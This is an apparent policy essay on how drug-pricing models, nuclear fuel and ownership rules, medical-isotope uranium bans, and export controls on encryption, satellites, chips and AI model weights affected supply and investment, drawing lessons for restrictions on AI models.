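Suppose a drug about to enter phase II has an equal chance of earning 1,000 or 200 if it reaches the market. Phase III costs 150 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the drug would earn 1,000, going ahead with phase III is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 150 = 450. If it would earn 200, going ahead is worth −30, so the company stops and gets zero. The average of the two outcomes is 225. If phase II succeeds 40% of the time, starting it is worth 0.4 × 225 = 90, so the company will start it if it costs 80.

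Suppose a new policy cuts the good outcome by a fifth, to 800. Phase III is worth 330 in the good case, the average falls to 165, and starting phase II is worth only 66, so the company drops the drug. But a similar drug that has already completed phase II with good prospects still goes ahead, because phase III is worth 330. The policy therefore has little effect on drugs that arrive in the next few years and a larger effect on later ones.

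CBO's published results show the same delay. In *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development*, Adams (2021) considered a policy that would reduce expected returns by 15% to 25% for the most profitable fifth of drugs. He projected that the number of new drugs would be 0.5% lower on average in the first decade and 8% lower in the third. Adams used Medicare data from 2010 to 2018 for revenue, including confidential rebates, and a survey of manufacturers for costs and success rates. He estimated or calibrated what he could not observe, such as the returns on drugs that companies had decided not to develop.

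CBO described its estimates as in the middle of a wide range of possible effects. The effect would be smaller if late trials cost more than assumed, and larger if companies paid more for capital. The estimates also depend on the method. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *CBO Updates Model for Assessing Policy Changes on Drug Innovation*, CBO had earlier estimated that a similar bill, which would cut worldwide revenue from new drugs by 19%, would lead to about eight fewer drugs, or 3%, over 2020 to 2029. That is six times the reduction that the later model estimated for the first decade, though the two policies were not identical.

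CBO has since replaced much of the model's data. The updated model uses total American revenue for each drug, companies' reported trial spending, and an 8.6% discount rate, and can distinguish between types of drug. It still takes the number of drugs emerging from early laboratory research as given, and it does not estimate effects on patients' health. OHE's *Is the Revised Congressional Budget Office Model of New Drug Development* argues that the model may understate the harm to innovation and should remain an academic exercise until CBO has tested it further. The British drug industry's trade association founded OHE, a London research institute, but OHE is right that a model of events 30 years away is hard to validate.

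The CBO result closest to an access restriction comes from a July letter (CBO 2025) on what would happen if the FDA took nine months longer to review new drugs. Most of the first year's approvals would move to the following year. Drugs would also become more expensive to develop, because at an 8.6% discount rate, waiting nine more months adds about 6% to the cost of money already spent. By the second decade, about 2% fewer drugs would reach the market, or roughly one fewer a year.

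Cuts to early research take even longer to show their effects. The National Institutes of Health pays for much of that research. In the same letter, CBO estimated that cutting the agency's funding by 10% would mean one fewer drug in the first decade, nine fewer in the second and 20 fewer in the third, according to RAPS, a regulatory professionals' association.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI. Sales of the best-selling drugs in CBO's data grow every year for at least 15 years after launch, so a nine-month delay removes a small part of their value. The frontier model in the earlier example is on the market for only 12 months, so the same delay would remove three quarters of its sales unless its replacement was also late. AI developers also start a new generation within months, so any effect on investment should appear much sooner than it does for drugs.

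## What did limits on nuclear material and reactor ownership do to supply and investment?

A power company that buys a nuclear reactor needs fuel for decades, so it has to judge how a supplier will behave long after signing a contract. During the 1970s, many foreign customers lost confidence in the United States, and much of the trade in reactor fuel moved to Europe. The US government also limited exports of weapons-grade uranium for medical use and banned foreign ownership of American reactors. Congress later rewrote both rules.

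### The closing of the order book

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that to about 3%. Uranium enriched much further can be used in bombs, so the US government wanted other countries to buy from its three plants instead of building their own. It also set conditions on how they could use the fuel. Until the mid-1970s, the US had almost no competitors outside the Soviet Union.

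The terms for buying uranium enrichment became less attractive in 1973. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) describes the original contract, which promised a reactor all the enrichment it needed for up to 30 years and let the customer order more at 180 days' notice. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the enrichment plants, replaced it with a contract that committed customers to fixed quantities for ten years. Customers had to sign eight years before the first delivery and pay part of the price in advance. The AEC made the change because it wanted firmer forecasts of demand and terms that a private enrichment company could also offer, not because of concerns about weapons.

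The Arab oil embargo followed within weeks, and orders for reactors soared. By 30 June 1974 the AEC had signed contracts to fuel reactors with a total capacity of 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Even with changes to its plants, it could fuel only about 320,000 megawatts, which left it 44,000 short. It stopped taking fuel orders that summer, and they did not resume until July 1978.

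An earlier GAO report describes how officials divided the last of the capacity. If they had filled requests in the order they arrived, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved six contracts from Japan to France, West Germany, Spain and Puerto Rico. It also favoured Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier promises, and it had already signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour presidential commitments. The AEC met the remaining 45 foreign requests with contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as fuel. President Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval, but nobody had yet committed to building the plant this would probably require.

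The AEC stopped taking new enrichment orders because it had run out of capacity, not because it distrusted its customers, but for a foreign power company without a contract the effect was much the same as a ban. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* warned that delay and uncertainty were leading foreign customers to look for other suppliers and to start or expand their own enrichment programmes.

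The European suppliers predated the closure. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had formed Urenco in 1971, and France and several partners had set up Eurodif in 1973, partly to avoid depending on one country. In the spring of 1974, European power companies showed little interest in American contracts because they hoped to buy from these two. Then Urenco's schedule slipped, France enlarged its reactor programme, and the AEC received 33 requests from Western Europe by the June deadline. The AEC therefore ran out of capacity just when European customers had begun to doubt their own suppliers. Urenco and Eurodif would probably have built their plants anyway, but the four-year closure helped them find customers.

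### The 1978 Act and lost reactor sales

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had obtained from Canada and other countries for what it had presented as a peaceful programme. Congress responded with the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which required countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear activities to international inspection before they could buy American reactors or fuel. The government also had to renegotiate existing agreements, and it sought a say over whether customers could extract plutonium from used fuel. The Act promised reliable supply to countries that complied.

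Congress also required GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to report on the Act's effects after three years. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) includes yearly figures for reactor exports, which give these averages:

| Period | Reactor capacity exported by all suppliers, per year | American share |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 6,200 megawatts | 86% |
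| 1974–1977 | 8,600 megawatts | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 3,300 megawatts | 39% |

Most of the fall in America's share came before the Act. If American companies had kept their 45% share from 1978 to 1980, they would have sold about 600 megawatts more, less than the capacity of one reactor. Foreign companies won eight orders in that period, but five were for heavy-water reactors in Romania and Argentina, a type that American companies did not make. American companies won four of the seven orders for other types of reactor.

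This count could understate the Act's effect. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, and the Commerce Department believed that Argentina chose one to avoid depending on enriched fuel. GAO was less sure, because Argentina had its own uranium and had already bought two similar reactors from the same German company.

Other customers' decisions were just as hard to explain. South Korea ordered four reactors from the American company Westinghouse after the Act, but insisted on the right to cancel if the export licences came late. In November 1980 it bought two from France, its first from a non-American supplier. Westinghouse and State Department officials thought American policy had contributed somewhat to that choice, but South Korea was apparently also keeping promises it had made in the mid-1970s. Spain had bought German reactors before the Act because they came with better financing,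 and it bought another in 1980.

The clearest loss was an Argentine contract for reactor components. An American company was a leading candidate, but Argentina had not accepted inspection of all its facilities. While the American and Argentine governments were still discussing the problem, the contract went to a German company. The American industry estimated the loss at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years.

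GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found little evidence that the Act itself caused lost sales, although earlier versions of the same policies had contributed to lost orders in Brazil and Iran. The 1981 report concluded that American companies were at some disadvantage, but that nobody could measure it. The Commerce Department objected that when a buyer has many reasons to go elsewhere, no single reason will look decisive, yet each still makes an American sale less likely. The department was right, and the same problem arises with customers who left Anthropic last summer because of a combination of price, competition and political risk.

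Contract terms are better evidence that customers worried about American policy. Some foreign buyers of enrichment obtained a clause letting them cancel their contracts at no charge if Congress added export conditions. Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American companies, asked for international bids for a new plant in 1980. It required each bidder's government to promise the export licences and enough enrichment for the plant's 40-year life. Taiwan was therefore asking for protection against future American decisions as well as existing ones.

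### Prices, surplus capacity and influence

The US government had contracts for about 71% of the uranium enrichment that other countries needed in 1979, and the Department of Energy expected that share to fall to 43% by 1990. GAO still described the American price as very competitive in 1980, so price does not explain why customers first turned to Europe.

Price became a better explanation soon afterwards. In the CBO study *Uranium Enrichment*, Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) put the American price at $140 per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, and the foreign price at $100 to $120. A large reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, so it could save $2 million to $4 million a year by switching. The American plants used an old process in which electricity made up 85% of the cost, while Urenco's centrifuges needed far less power. American law also required the government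 to recover its full costs from customers, while foreign suppliers could cut prices to keep their customers.

By then the world had too many enrichment plants. Bodde (1985), also of CBO, told a House subcommittee that the four main suppliers could produce 42 million units a year, while demand in 1983 was less than 18 million. He estimated that only about 20% of projected demand was likely to respond to price. Many other customers had committed to foreign suppliers and seemed unlikely to buy from America at any price.

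European governments paid a lot for their independence. In 1989 GAO reported that Urenco and Eurodif were charging their own partners $178 and $193 per unit, while offering other customers less than the American price of $117. The partners were paying 52% to 65% more than the American price, or roughly $6 million to $8 million extra a year for a large reactor. Part of the extra money paid for plants the partners had built for demand that never came, so a well-planned alternative would have cost less.

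The US government also built too much. When Congress authorised a fourth plant in December 1975, officials expected demand for American enrichment to reach 37.2 million units in 1985. By June 1980 they expected 22 million, and the existing plants were running at about 40% of capacity. The government had spent $2.3 billion on the new plant by 1985, when it chose a different technology. The 1974 shortage ended when people stopped believing the forecasts for nuclear power, but the United States and Europe had both invested as if it were permanent.

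As its market share fell, the United States also lost influence over how other countries used nuclear technology. GAO concluded in 1980 that no country could use enrichment to dictate to others anymore. But it saw an advantage in having several suppliers in politically stable countries, because a government that could choose between them would find it harder to justify building its own plant. The United States could therefore lose sales without setting back its goal of stopping the spread of weapons, as long as the new suppliers shared that goal, as Urenco's member countries did.

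### Weapons-grade uranium for medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive substance, to scan hearts and bones. It comes from molybdenum-99, which loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it. For decades, most producers made molybdenum-99 by putting pieces of highly enriched uranium, called targets, into research reactors. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains more than 93% (Physics Today, *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion*, 2022). The United States supplied much of the highly enriched uranium for these targets.

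Congress limited exports of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A foreign reactor could get it only if no suitable low-enriched fuel or target existed, its operator promised to switch once one did, and the United States was actively developing one. Producers of medical isotopes said the limits put patients' supply at risk. In 2005 Congress exempted exports for making medical isotopes to Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands, where the main producers worked or got their material. The exemption also removed much of the producers' reason to convert to low-enriched uranium.

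The 2005 law asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, whether conversion was feasible. To pass the law's financial test, conversion had to raise the average cost of production by less than 10%. The Academies reported in 2009 that they saw no technical obstacle and that at least three of the four large producers could probably meet the test. The effect on patients would be smaller, because the isotope makes up only part of the price of a scan. If the isotope accounted for 5% of that price, a 10% rise in its cost would make the scan 0.5% more expensive.

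Supply failed soon afterwards, when the largest producing reactors, in Canada and the Netherlands, were both out of service for several months in 2010. Export limits were not the cause. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency explained in an economic study that year why so few other reactors could replace them. Governments had built the existing reactors for research and paid for them long before, so the operators charged isotope producers little more than the extra cost of irradiating a target. A private company that had to recover the cost of a new reactor could not compete at those prices. The agency calculated that irradiation made up well under 1% of what health systems paid for a scan, so operators could have charged much more without a noticeable effect on patients.

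Suppose an old reactor charges 20 for a service that would cost 100 at a new one. If a ban on highly enriched uranium raises both figures by 10%, the gap widens from 80 to 88, but a new supplier would stay out of the market with or without the ban. The ban therefore explains little of the lack of new suppliers.

### The sufficient-supply test

Congress tried a different approach in the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which became law on 2 January 2013. The Act supported new producers first and scheduled a ban on exports of highly enriched uranium for seven years later. The ban would start only if the secretaries of energy and health jointly certified that producers could meet American patients' needs without highly enriched uranium and that exports were no longer necessary to meet them. Otherwise the energy secretary could delay the ban by up to six years by certifying that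 supply was insufficient and that exports were the most effective temporary way to increase it. In export-control law, by contrast, foreign alternatives are usually an argument for lifting a limit.

The Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production* (2020) announced that supply was still insufficient under this test and delayed the ban. The department had asked for public comments and consulted the FDA. It limited the delay to two years, although the law permitted six, which kept pressure on producers to convert.

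The two secretaries signed the opposite finding in December 2021, and the ban took effect on 2 January 2022. The Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021) gives the reasons. Three of the four big producers had switched to low-enriched uranium, and the fourth expected to finish in 2022. An outside market analysis and the agencies' experts supported the finding. The department thought two other isotopes, iodine-131 and xenon-133, might run short, but concluded that exporting highly enriched uranium would not prevent this.

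The department said that the world could now produce enough, provided that producers coordinated and could increase output when one of them had a problem. This finding was about capacity, not what hospitals would actually receive, and the test did not cover the number of suppliers, their locations or their prices. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022), the foreign producers that had received American uranium had historically provided most of the US supply.

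Those omissions mattered for the American companies that Congress had hoped to establish. In 2018 the FDA approved the first American production of molybdenum-99 in nearly 30 years, by a Wisconsin company, NorthStar, but in 2023 NorthStar announced that it would stop production. American hospitals went back to relying on imports, mostly from old reactors, and repairs at the Dutch reactor caused another shortage in late 2024. The law ended the trade in weapons-grade uranium without an obvious loss to patients, but it did not make the supply of molybdenum-99 much more secure.

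A comparable rule for a restricted AI model would let existing users keep access until officials confirm that they can get an adequate substitute. This would be harder to judge for AI models than for medical isotopes, because a hospital needs the same isotope every week, while a model that is adequate in January may no longer meet users' needs by June.

### Foreign owners of American reactors

Since 1954 the Atomic Energy Act has barred any company from holding a reactor licence if a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates it. The law sets no percentage limit on foreign ownership, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has to judge each case. The NRC cannot license an applicant that fails this test, even if its reactor design is safe.

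The ban on foreign ownership of reactors stopped one large project directly. UniStar, a joint venture of the American company Constellation and the French state-controlled company EDF, applied to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In 2010 Constellation sold its half to EDF, making UniStar entirely French-owned. The NRC's licensing board ruled in August 2012 that UniStar could not hold a licence and gave it 60 days to find an American partner. UniStar did not find one, the commissioners let the ruling stand in March 2013, and UniStar withdrew its application in 2015.

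The ban was only one of the reactor's problems, so not all of the lost investment can be attributed to it. Constellation left because it objected to a fee of about $880 million for a federal loan guarantee, and cheap natural gas had lowered the price at which a new reactor could sell its power. EDF then had almost two years to find an American partner before the board ruled. If the project had looked profitable, a minority investor or a pension fund might well have joined.

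A project in Texas supports this interpretation. The Japanese company Toshiba owned about 10% of the venture that planned two more reactors at the South Texas plant, but was paying most of the bills. NRC staff objected that this gave Toshiba too much control, but the licensing board decided in 2014 that the venture's safeguards were adequate. The NRC issued the licences in 2016, but nobody built the reactors because they were not worth building, even with foreign money allowed.

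When the commissioners upheld the Calvert Cliffs ruling, they also told their staff to reconsider how the agency applied the ban. The staff's 2014 review favoured looking at what a foreign investor could control, and at measures to limit that control, instead of relying mainly on the investor's share of the company. Typical measures put American citizens in charge of safety and security decisions. Only Congress could remove the ban, but the staff could make its application more predictable with this approach.

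Congress eased the restriction on foreign ownership of reactors in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act. The NRC may now license a company whose owners, including governments, come from India or a member country of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The NRC must first find that the licence would not endanger national security or public health and safety, and the law excludes some countries and companies under sanctions. France's EDF could therefore apply today as sole owner. By contrast, the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's models treated French and Russian engineers the same.

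The effect of this change on investment will be hard to isolate, because technology companies began signing large contracts for nuclear power at about the same time, and new tax credits had already improved the economics of reactors. Any of these could explain a rise in foreign investment after 2024. A better test would compare projects that need a foreign majority owner, which the old law blocked, with projects that need only a foreign minority partner, which it usually allowed.

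### How the NRC weighs new requirements against their cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for decades compared costs and benefits when considering new requirements for existing reactors. Under its "backfit" rule, a new requirement must substantially increase safety or security, and the increase must justify the cost. The rule exempts requirements necessary for adequate protection of the public. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

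To compare safety with money, the NRC puts a price on radiation. It multiplies $9 million, its value for preventing one death, by a risk of 0.00058 for each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. The result is about $5,200 per person-rem. Suppose that a new pump lowers the chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 a year for 30 years, and that the accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. Before discounting, the benefit is

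(1 / 100,000) × 30 × 5,000,000 × $5,200 = $7.8 million.

The NRC could require the pump if it cost $5 million, but at $10 million only if adequate protection depended on it. Until 2022 the NRC used $2,000 per person-rem, which would have cut the benefit to $3 million and ruled out the $5 million pump as well. A complete analysis would also count property damage and the power lost during installation.

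A regulatory impact assessment is an official estimate of a rule's costs, benefits and side effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1997 handbook for these assessments lists antitrust considerations among the effects to examine, which is unusual for a safety agency. But the handbook treats antitrust mainly as a legal check and does not put a dollar value on weaker competition or on companies deciding not to enter the market.

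The backfit rule can favour established companies because it generally protects existing licence holders but not companies that have yet to apply. If a new NRC standard adds $50 million to the cost of each reactor and the NRC cannot justify imposing it on old plants, only newcomers pay. An AI licensing system that exempted models already on sale would have the same effect.

Beyond cost tests for individual requirements, reforms in 2025 changed the NRC's mission and fees. In January, as the ADVANCE Act required, the agency adopted a new mission statement that adds efficient licensing to its goal of protecting the public. From October it charged developers of advanced reactors $148 an hour for much of its review work, instead of $318. At those rates, a 50,000-hour review would cost $7.4 million instead of $15.9 million, a saving that matters more to a start-up than to a large utility.

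In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much broader revision of the NRC's rules. He called for a decision on most new reactor applications within 18 months. He also told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside the risks, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation cause some harm. The NRC had until February 2026 to propose the new rules and until November to complete them.

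The assumption about small doses also affects the cost test. If half of the exposure in the pump example came from doses that the NRC no longer counted, the benefit would fall from $7.8 million to $3.9 million, and the $5 million pump would fail the test. Reactor owners would then face fewer new requirements, even with the backfit rule's wording unchanged. It will take years to see whether this attracts investment, because companies need several years to plan and build a reactor. The effect will also be hard to separate from that of federal loans and data centres' demand for electricity, which are encouraging the same projects.

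## What did export controls on encryption, satellites and chips do to the industries they covered?

Foreign buyers of American reactors worried that the US government would change the terms of supply after they had signed. Customers for American encryption software, satellites and chips later had the same worry, and public bodies tried to measure how much it cost the sellers. The data these bodies used improved over time, from a questionnaire that most companies ignored to daily share prices and confidential bank records.

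### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, which companies could export only with the State Department's approval. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under much easier rules. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages.

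Software companies complained that they were losing customers for no benefit, and in late 1994 the White House ordered a study, which the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) completed in July 1995. Reinsch (1996) described the study's methods to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commerce asked staff at 31 embassies about local demand and sent a questionnaire to about 200 software firms, of which 36 replied. The NSA tested 28 foreign products.

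The study found little harm so far to makers of general-purpose software, such as word processors, because they had few foreign competitors and their customers did not choose the software for its encryption. Companies that sold only security products were worse off, because weakening the encryption would have made their products pointless. Many of these companies sold only in the United States, so they could not say how much they would have sold elsewhere.

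The NSA found some foreign encryption products less secure than advertised, according to a press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. The agency had an interest in this finding because it wanted to keep the controls. But a National Research Council committee found similar flaws when it read foreign companies' brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a key only one character long. Weak foreign products could still take sales from American ones because customers had no good way to check sellers' security claims.

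*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) explains why nobody could reliably estimate how much American companies lost to export controls on encryption. If a foreign company rejects a $100 program because its encryption, worth $2 by itself, is too weak, the seller loses $100, but an estimate based on the market for encryption would count only $2. Some foreign customers never invited American companies to bid, perhaps because of the controls or the price. One industry group counted $160 million of known losses in 1993, while another said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market even to within a factor of 100.

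Licensing statistics did not help much either. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications within weeks. Companies replied that the figures left out products they had dropped after officials informally warned them that they would refuse a license.

The controls also affected American customers, even though they were free to buy any encryption they liked. About half of American information technology companies' sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, so many of these companies sold the weaker version everywhere. Netscape offered 128-bit encryption in the boxed version of its web browser but only 40-bit encryption in the downloadable version, which most Americans used because it was more convenient. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, as intended, but had also weakened many products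 at home and put American companies' future position at risk.

The government loosened the controls in stages. In December 1996 it moved commercial encryption to Commerce's more lenient export list (Bureau of Export Administration, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, 1996). In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers outside seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The products still needed a technical review, but a company could normally start exporting 30 days after submitting a complete request (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, 2000). Commerce also promised to act if the European Union freed its exporters further. That October, Commerce dropped the 30-day wait for exports to EU members and eight other countries.

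Foreign competition clearly influenced the decisions to relax encryption controls, but so did the growth of online shopping, which needed strong encryption. American companies went on to dominate browsers, operating systems and cloud services, so general-purpose software did not suffer the lasting damage they had feared. That does not prove the controls were harmless, because Washington relaxed them before foreign competitors had caught up.

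### Satellites

Satellite makers, by contrast, came under tighter controls. The State Department controlled commercial communications satellites as munitions until 1996, when the government moved them to the Commerce Department's list. Then a congressional investigation found that engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China work out why one of its rockets had failed. Congress put the satellites and all related parts back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999. From then on, an American company needed approval at nearly every step of a foreign sale, including marketing and returns.

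Eight years later the Air Force and Commerce assessed the effects. Commerce sent a compulsory survey to 274 companies and business units and received 202 usable replies, about half of them from exporters. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) combined the answers with market data, which show American companies losing ground on every measure:

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
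|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, high (geostationary) orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

How much of this decline the controls caused is disputed. The second row exaggerates it because American companies built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two low-orbit networks that needed dozens each in the late 1990s. Leaving out low-orbit satellites reduces the fall from 19 percentage points to 10. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to the controls. Customers order a satellite several years before its launch, so they must have ordered many of the satellites launched between 1994 and 1998 while the State Department was still in charge. American companies won 72% of the high-orbit market in those years despite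 the department's stricter rules.

They also had other problems. Respondents complained that European governments preferred to buy from European companies, and said that 37% of the competing foreign products were hard to beat on cost. American rockets' share of the international commercial market fell from 40% to 20% at about the same time. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed that fall mainly to price and to the end of the low-orbit launches.

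The companies blamed the State Department's rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Foreign sales in those four years came to about $13.6 billion, so by this count the rules cost companies roughly 15% of what they could have sold abroad. Most of the losses came from delay. The department refused less than 1% of licence applications, but approval to share technical information with a foreign customer took more than three months on average.

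That explains only part of the lost market share. If American companies had kept 63% of satellite-building revenue from 2003 to 2006, they would have earned about $8.4 billion more. Even if all the reported losses were in satellite building, they would account for only 28% of that gap. Companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses because they wanted looser rules, but they could not count customers who had stopped approaching them.

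Some customers deliberately avoided American parts. European companies advertised products as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. Using one American component could give the US government a say in where a European company sold the whole satellite. According to the survey report, the European Space Agency studied the problem for a year, and French components then replaced American ones in a redesigned star tracker, a camera used to work out which way a satellite is pointing. Some American companies also said that the agency was paying to develop substitutes. An American supplier would not know it had lost such a sale, because nobody had asked it for a quote, and it would have little chance of winning the business back once the new part worked.

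Complying with the controls cost the space industry about $49 million a year, only 0.1% of its sales, but the burden was heavier for small suppliers. More than half of the makers of simple components and materials thought they were poorly placed to compete abroad or could not compete there at all. One was leaving the space business, partly because some foreign customers refused to buy anything that needed a State Department licence. Large companies could rely on American demand. The industry's sales grew by 44% between 2003 and 2006, and its research spending grew by about 8% a year, so the controls did not cause a general fall in investment.

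In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that the government could safely move most commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Congress restored the president's power to do so in January 2013, and new rules followed in 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. The effect of this reform is even harder to isolate than that of the 1999 change, because SpaceX soon began launching thousands of its own Starlink internet satellites, which dominate any satellite count since then.

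### Suppliers to blacklisted Chinese companies

The best measurements come from controls on particular customers. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with controlled American products, and the department usually refuses the licence. It added the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025) examined what happened to American suppliers when their Chinese customers were put on this list or two similar ones, in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Many of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, so the results cover more than chips.

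The first analysis was an event study of share prices around each listing, which used an earlier period to estimate how a supplier's shares normally moved with the market. If a share that normally matches the market falls 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −2.5%. Across 250 events between 2010 and 2022, suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% by this measure over the following 20 days, mostly in the first few. There was no clear fall beforehand. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156.

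The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, and it may partly reflect fear of Chinese retaliation or of further controls. It is also an average loss multiplied by the number of companies, so a few very large suppliers may account for much of it.

Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They tracked both groups from three years before a customer was listed to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and their employment fell by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that companies responded to the loss by cutting staff rather than abandoning long-term plans.

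Suppliers cut more ties than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that Commerce had not listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They probably feared being held liable if these customers resold to a listed company. Anthropic's June shutdown also went further than the order required.

Companies that lost Chinese customers did not replace them within three years, either at home or in allied countries. The American share of their customers rose only because the total shrank. If a company has ten customers, four of them American, losing one Chinese customer without finding a new one raises the American share from 40% to 44%. The customer data come from company filings, websites and news reports, so they may miss some small new buyers, but the fall in revenue suggests that sales to any such buyers did not make up for the losses.

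The controls also affected bank lending to exporters. Confidential Federal Reserve records cover loans from 38 large banks to 331 exporters, 71 of which had lost a customer to the controls. After a customer was listed, banks gave the affected exporters less in term loans, charged them higher interest margins and required earlier repayment, but did not reduce their credit lines. A restriction can therefore raise a supplier's cost of capital even when the government has no complaint about the supplier.

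The estimates for sales and staff may be too large because the researchers left out 17 of the 156 suppliers, whose biggest share-price fall did not come from the first listing of a customer. They report broadly similar but noisier results with all suppliers included. The estimates also cover only the harm to suppliers, so they cannot show whether the controls were worth it.

### How Chinese buyers replaced American suppliers

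The listed Chinese companies adjusted faster than their American suppliers. They lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers outside the United States that already sold to them earned more revenue after a listing, especially those in countries allied with America. Listed companies bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, for several years, until American pressure led the Dutch government to restrict those sales too.

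The number of suppliers doesn't measure quality, though, and a company with two new Chinese suppliers may still have worse chips than before. After the United States tightened its export controls on China in 2007, Chinese importers of the affected goods bought far less from the United States and did not make up the difference from other countries. They also increased their spending on research and development by about half. The controls worked in the short run but gave these importers a reason to develop substitutes for the American goods.

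The market for AI chips has since moved in the same direction. The US government restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell there. In April 2025 the government required a licence for one of these, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, though he was arguing against the controls, so the figure is not neutral evidence. The US government allowed H20 sales again that summer, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. American suppliers may not win customers back when a control ends if the customers' government now prefers domestic products.

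### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to AI models. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allies. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take over 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶.

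The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Guarding a model's weights made little sense when anyone could download a better model. The limit would therefore have risen whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model, even if that developer was Chinese and beyond the reach of American rules.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, saying the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. There is no useful record of the rule's market effects. The effects on ordinary customers would probably have been small because the rule, unlike the order of June 2026, did not cut off remote use.

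### Foreign availability as a legal test

If foreign companies sell an equally good product, an export control may reduce American companies' sales without keeping the product from anyone. Export lawyers call this foreign availability, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out a formal test for it. An exporter can submit evidence, such as catalogues, sales receipts and eyewitness reports, that a country can get a comparable product from a non-American source in a large enough quantity to make the control ineffective. Once the bureau opens an assessment, the commerce secretary has four months to decide.

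If the secretary agrees with the exporter, the licence requirement ends unless the president overrides the decision on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, or up to 18 if the president reports progress, and during that time the government has to negotiate with the foreign supplier's government to stop the sales. If the talks fail, the bureau must lift the control.

The test is hard to pass because, for rival countries such as China, a sufficient quantity means enough to meet the country's military needs. Suppose those needs are 1,000 machines a year and a Dutch company can deliver 300. American companies may lose every sale to the Dutch one, but the control would stay in place because it still keeps 700 machines out. The test measures whether a control works, not what it costs exporters, so a company can lose its market long before it wins a case for lifting the control.

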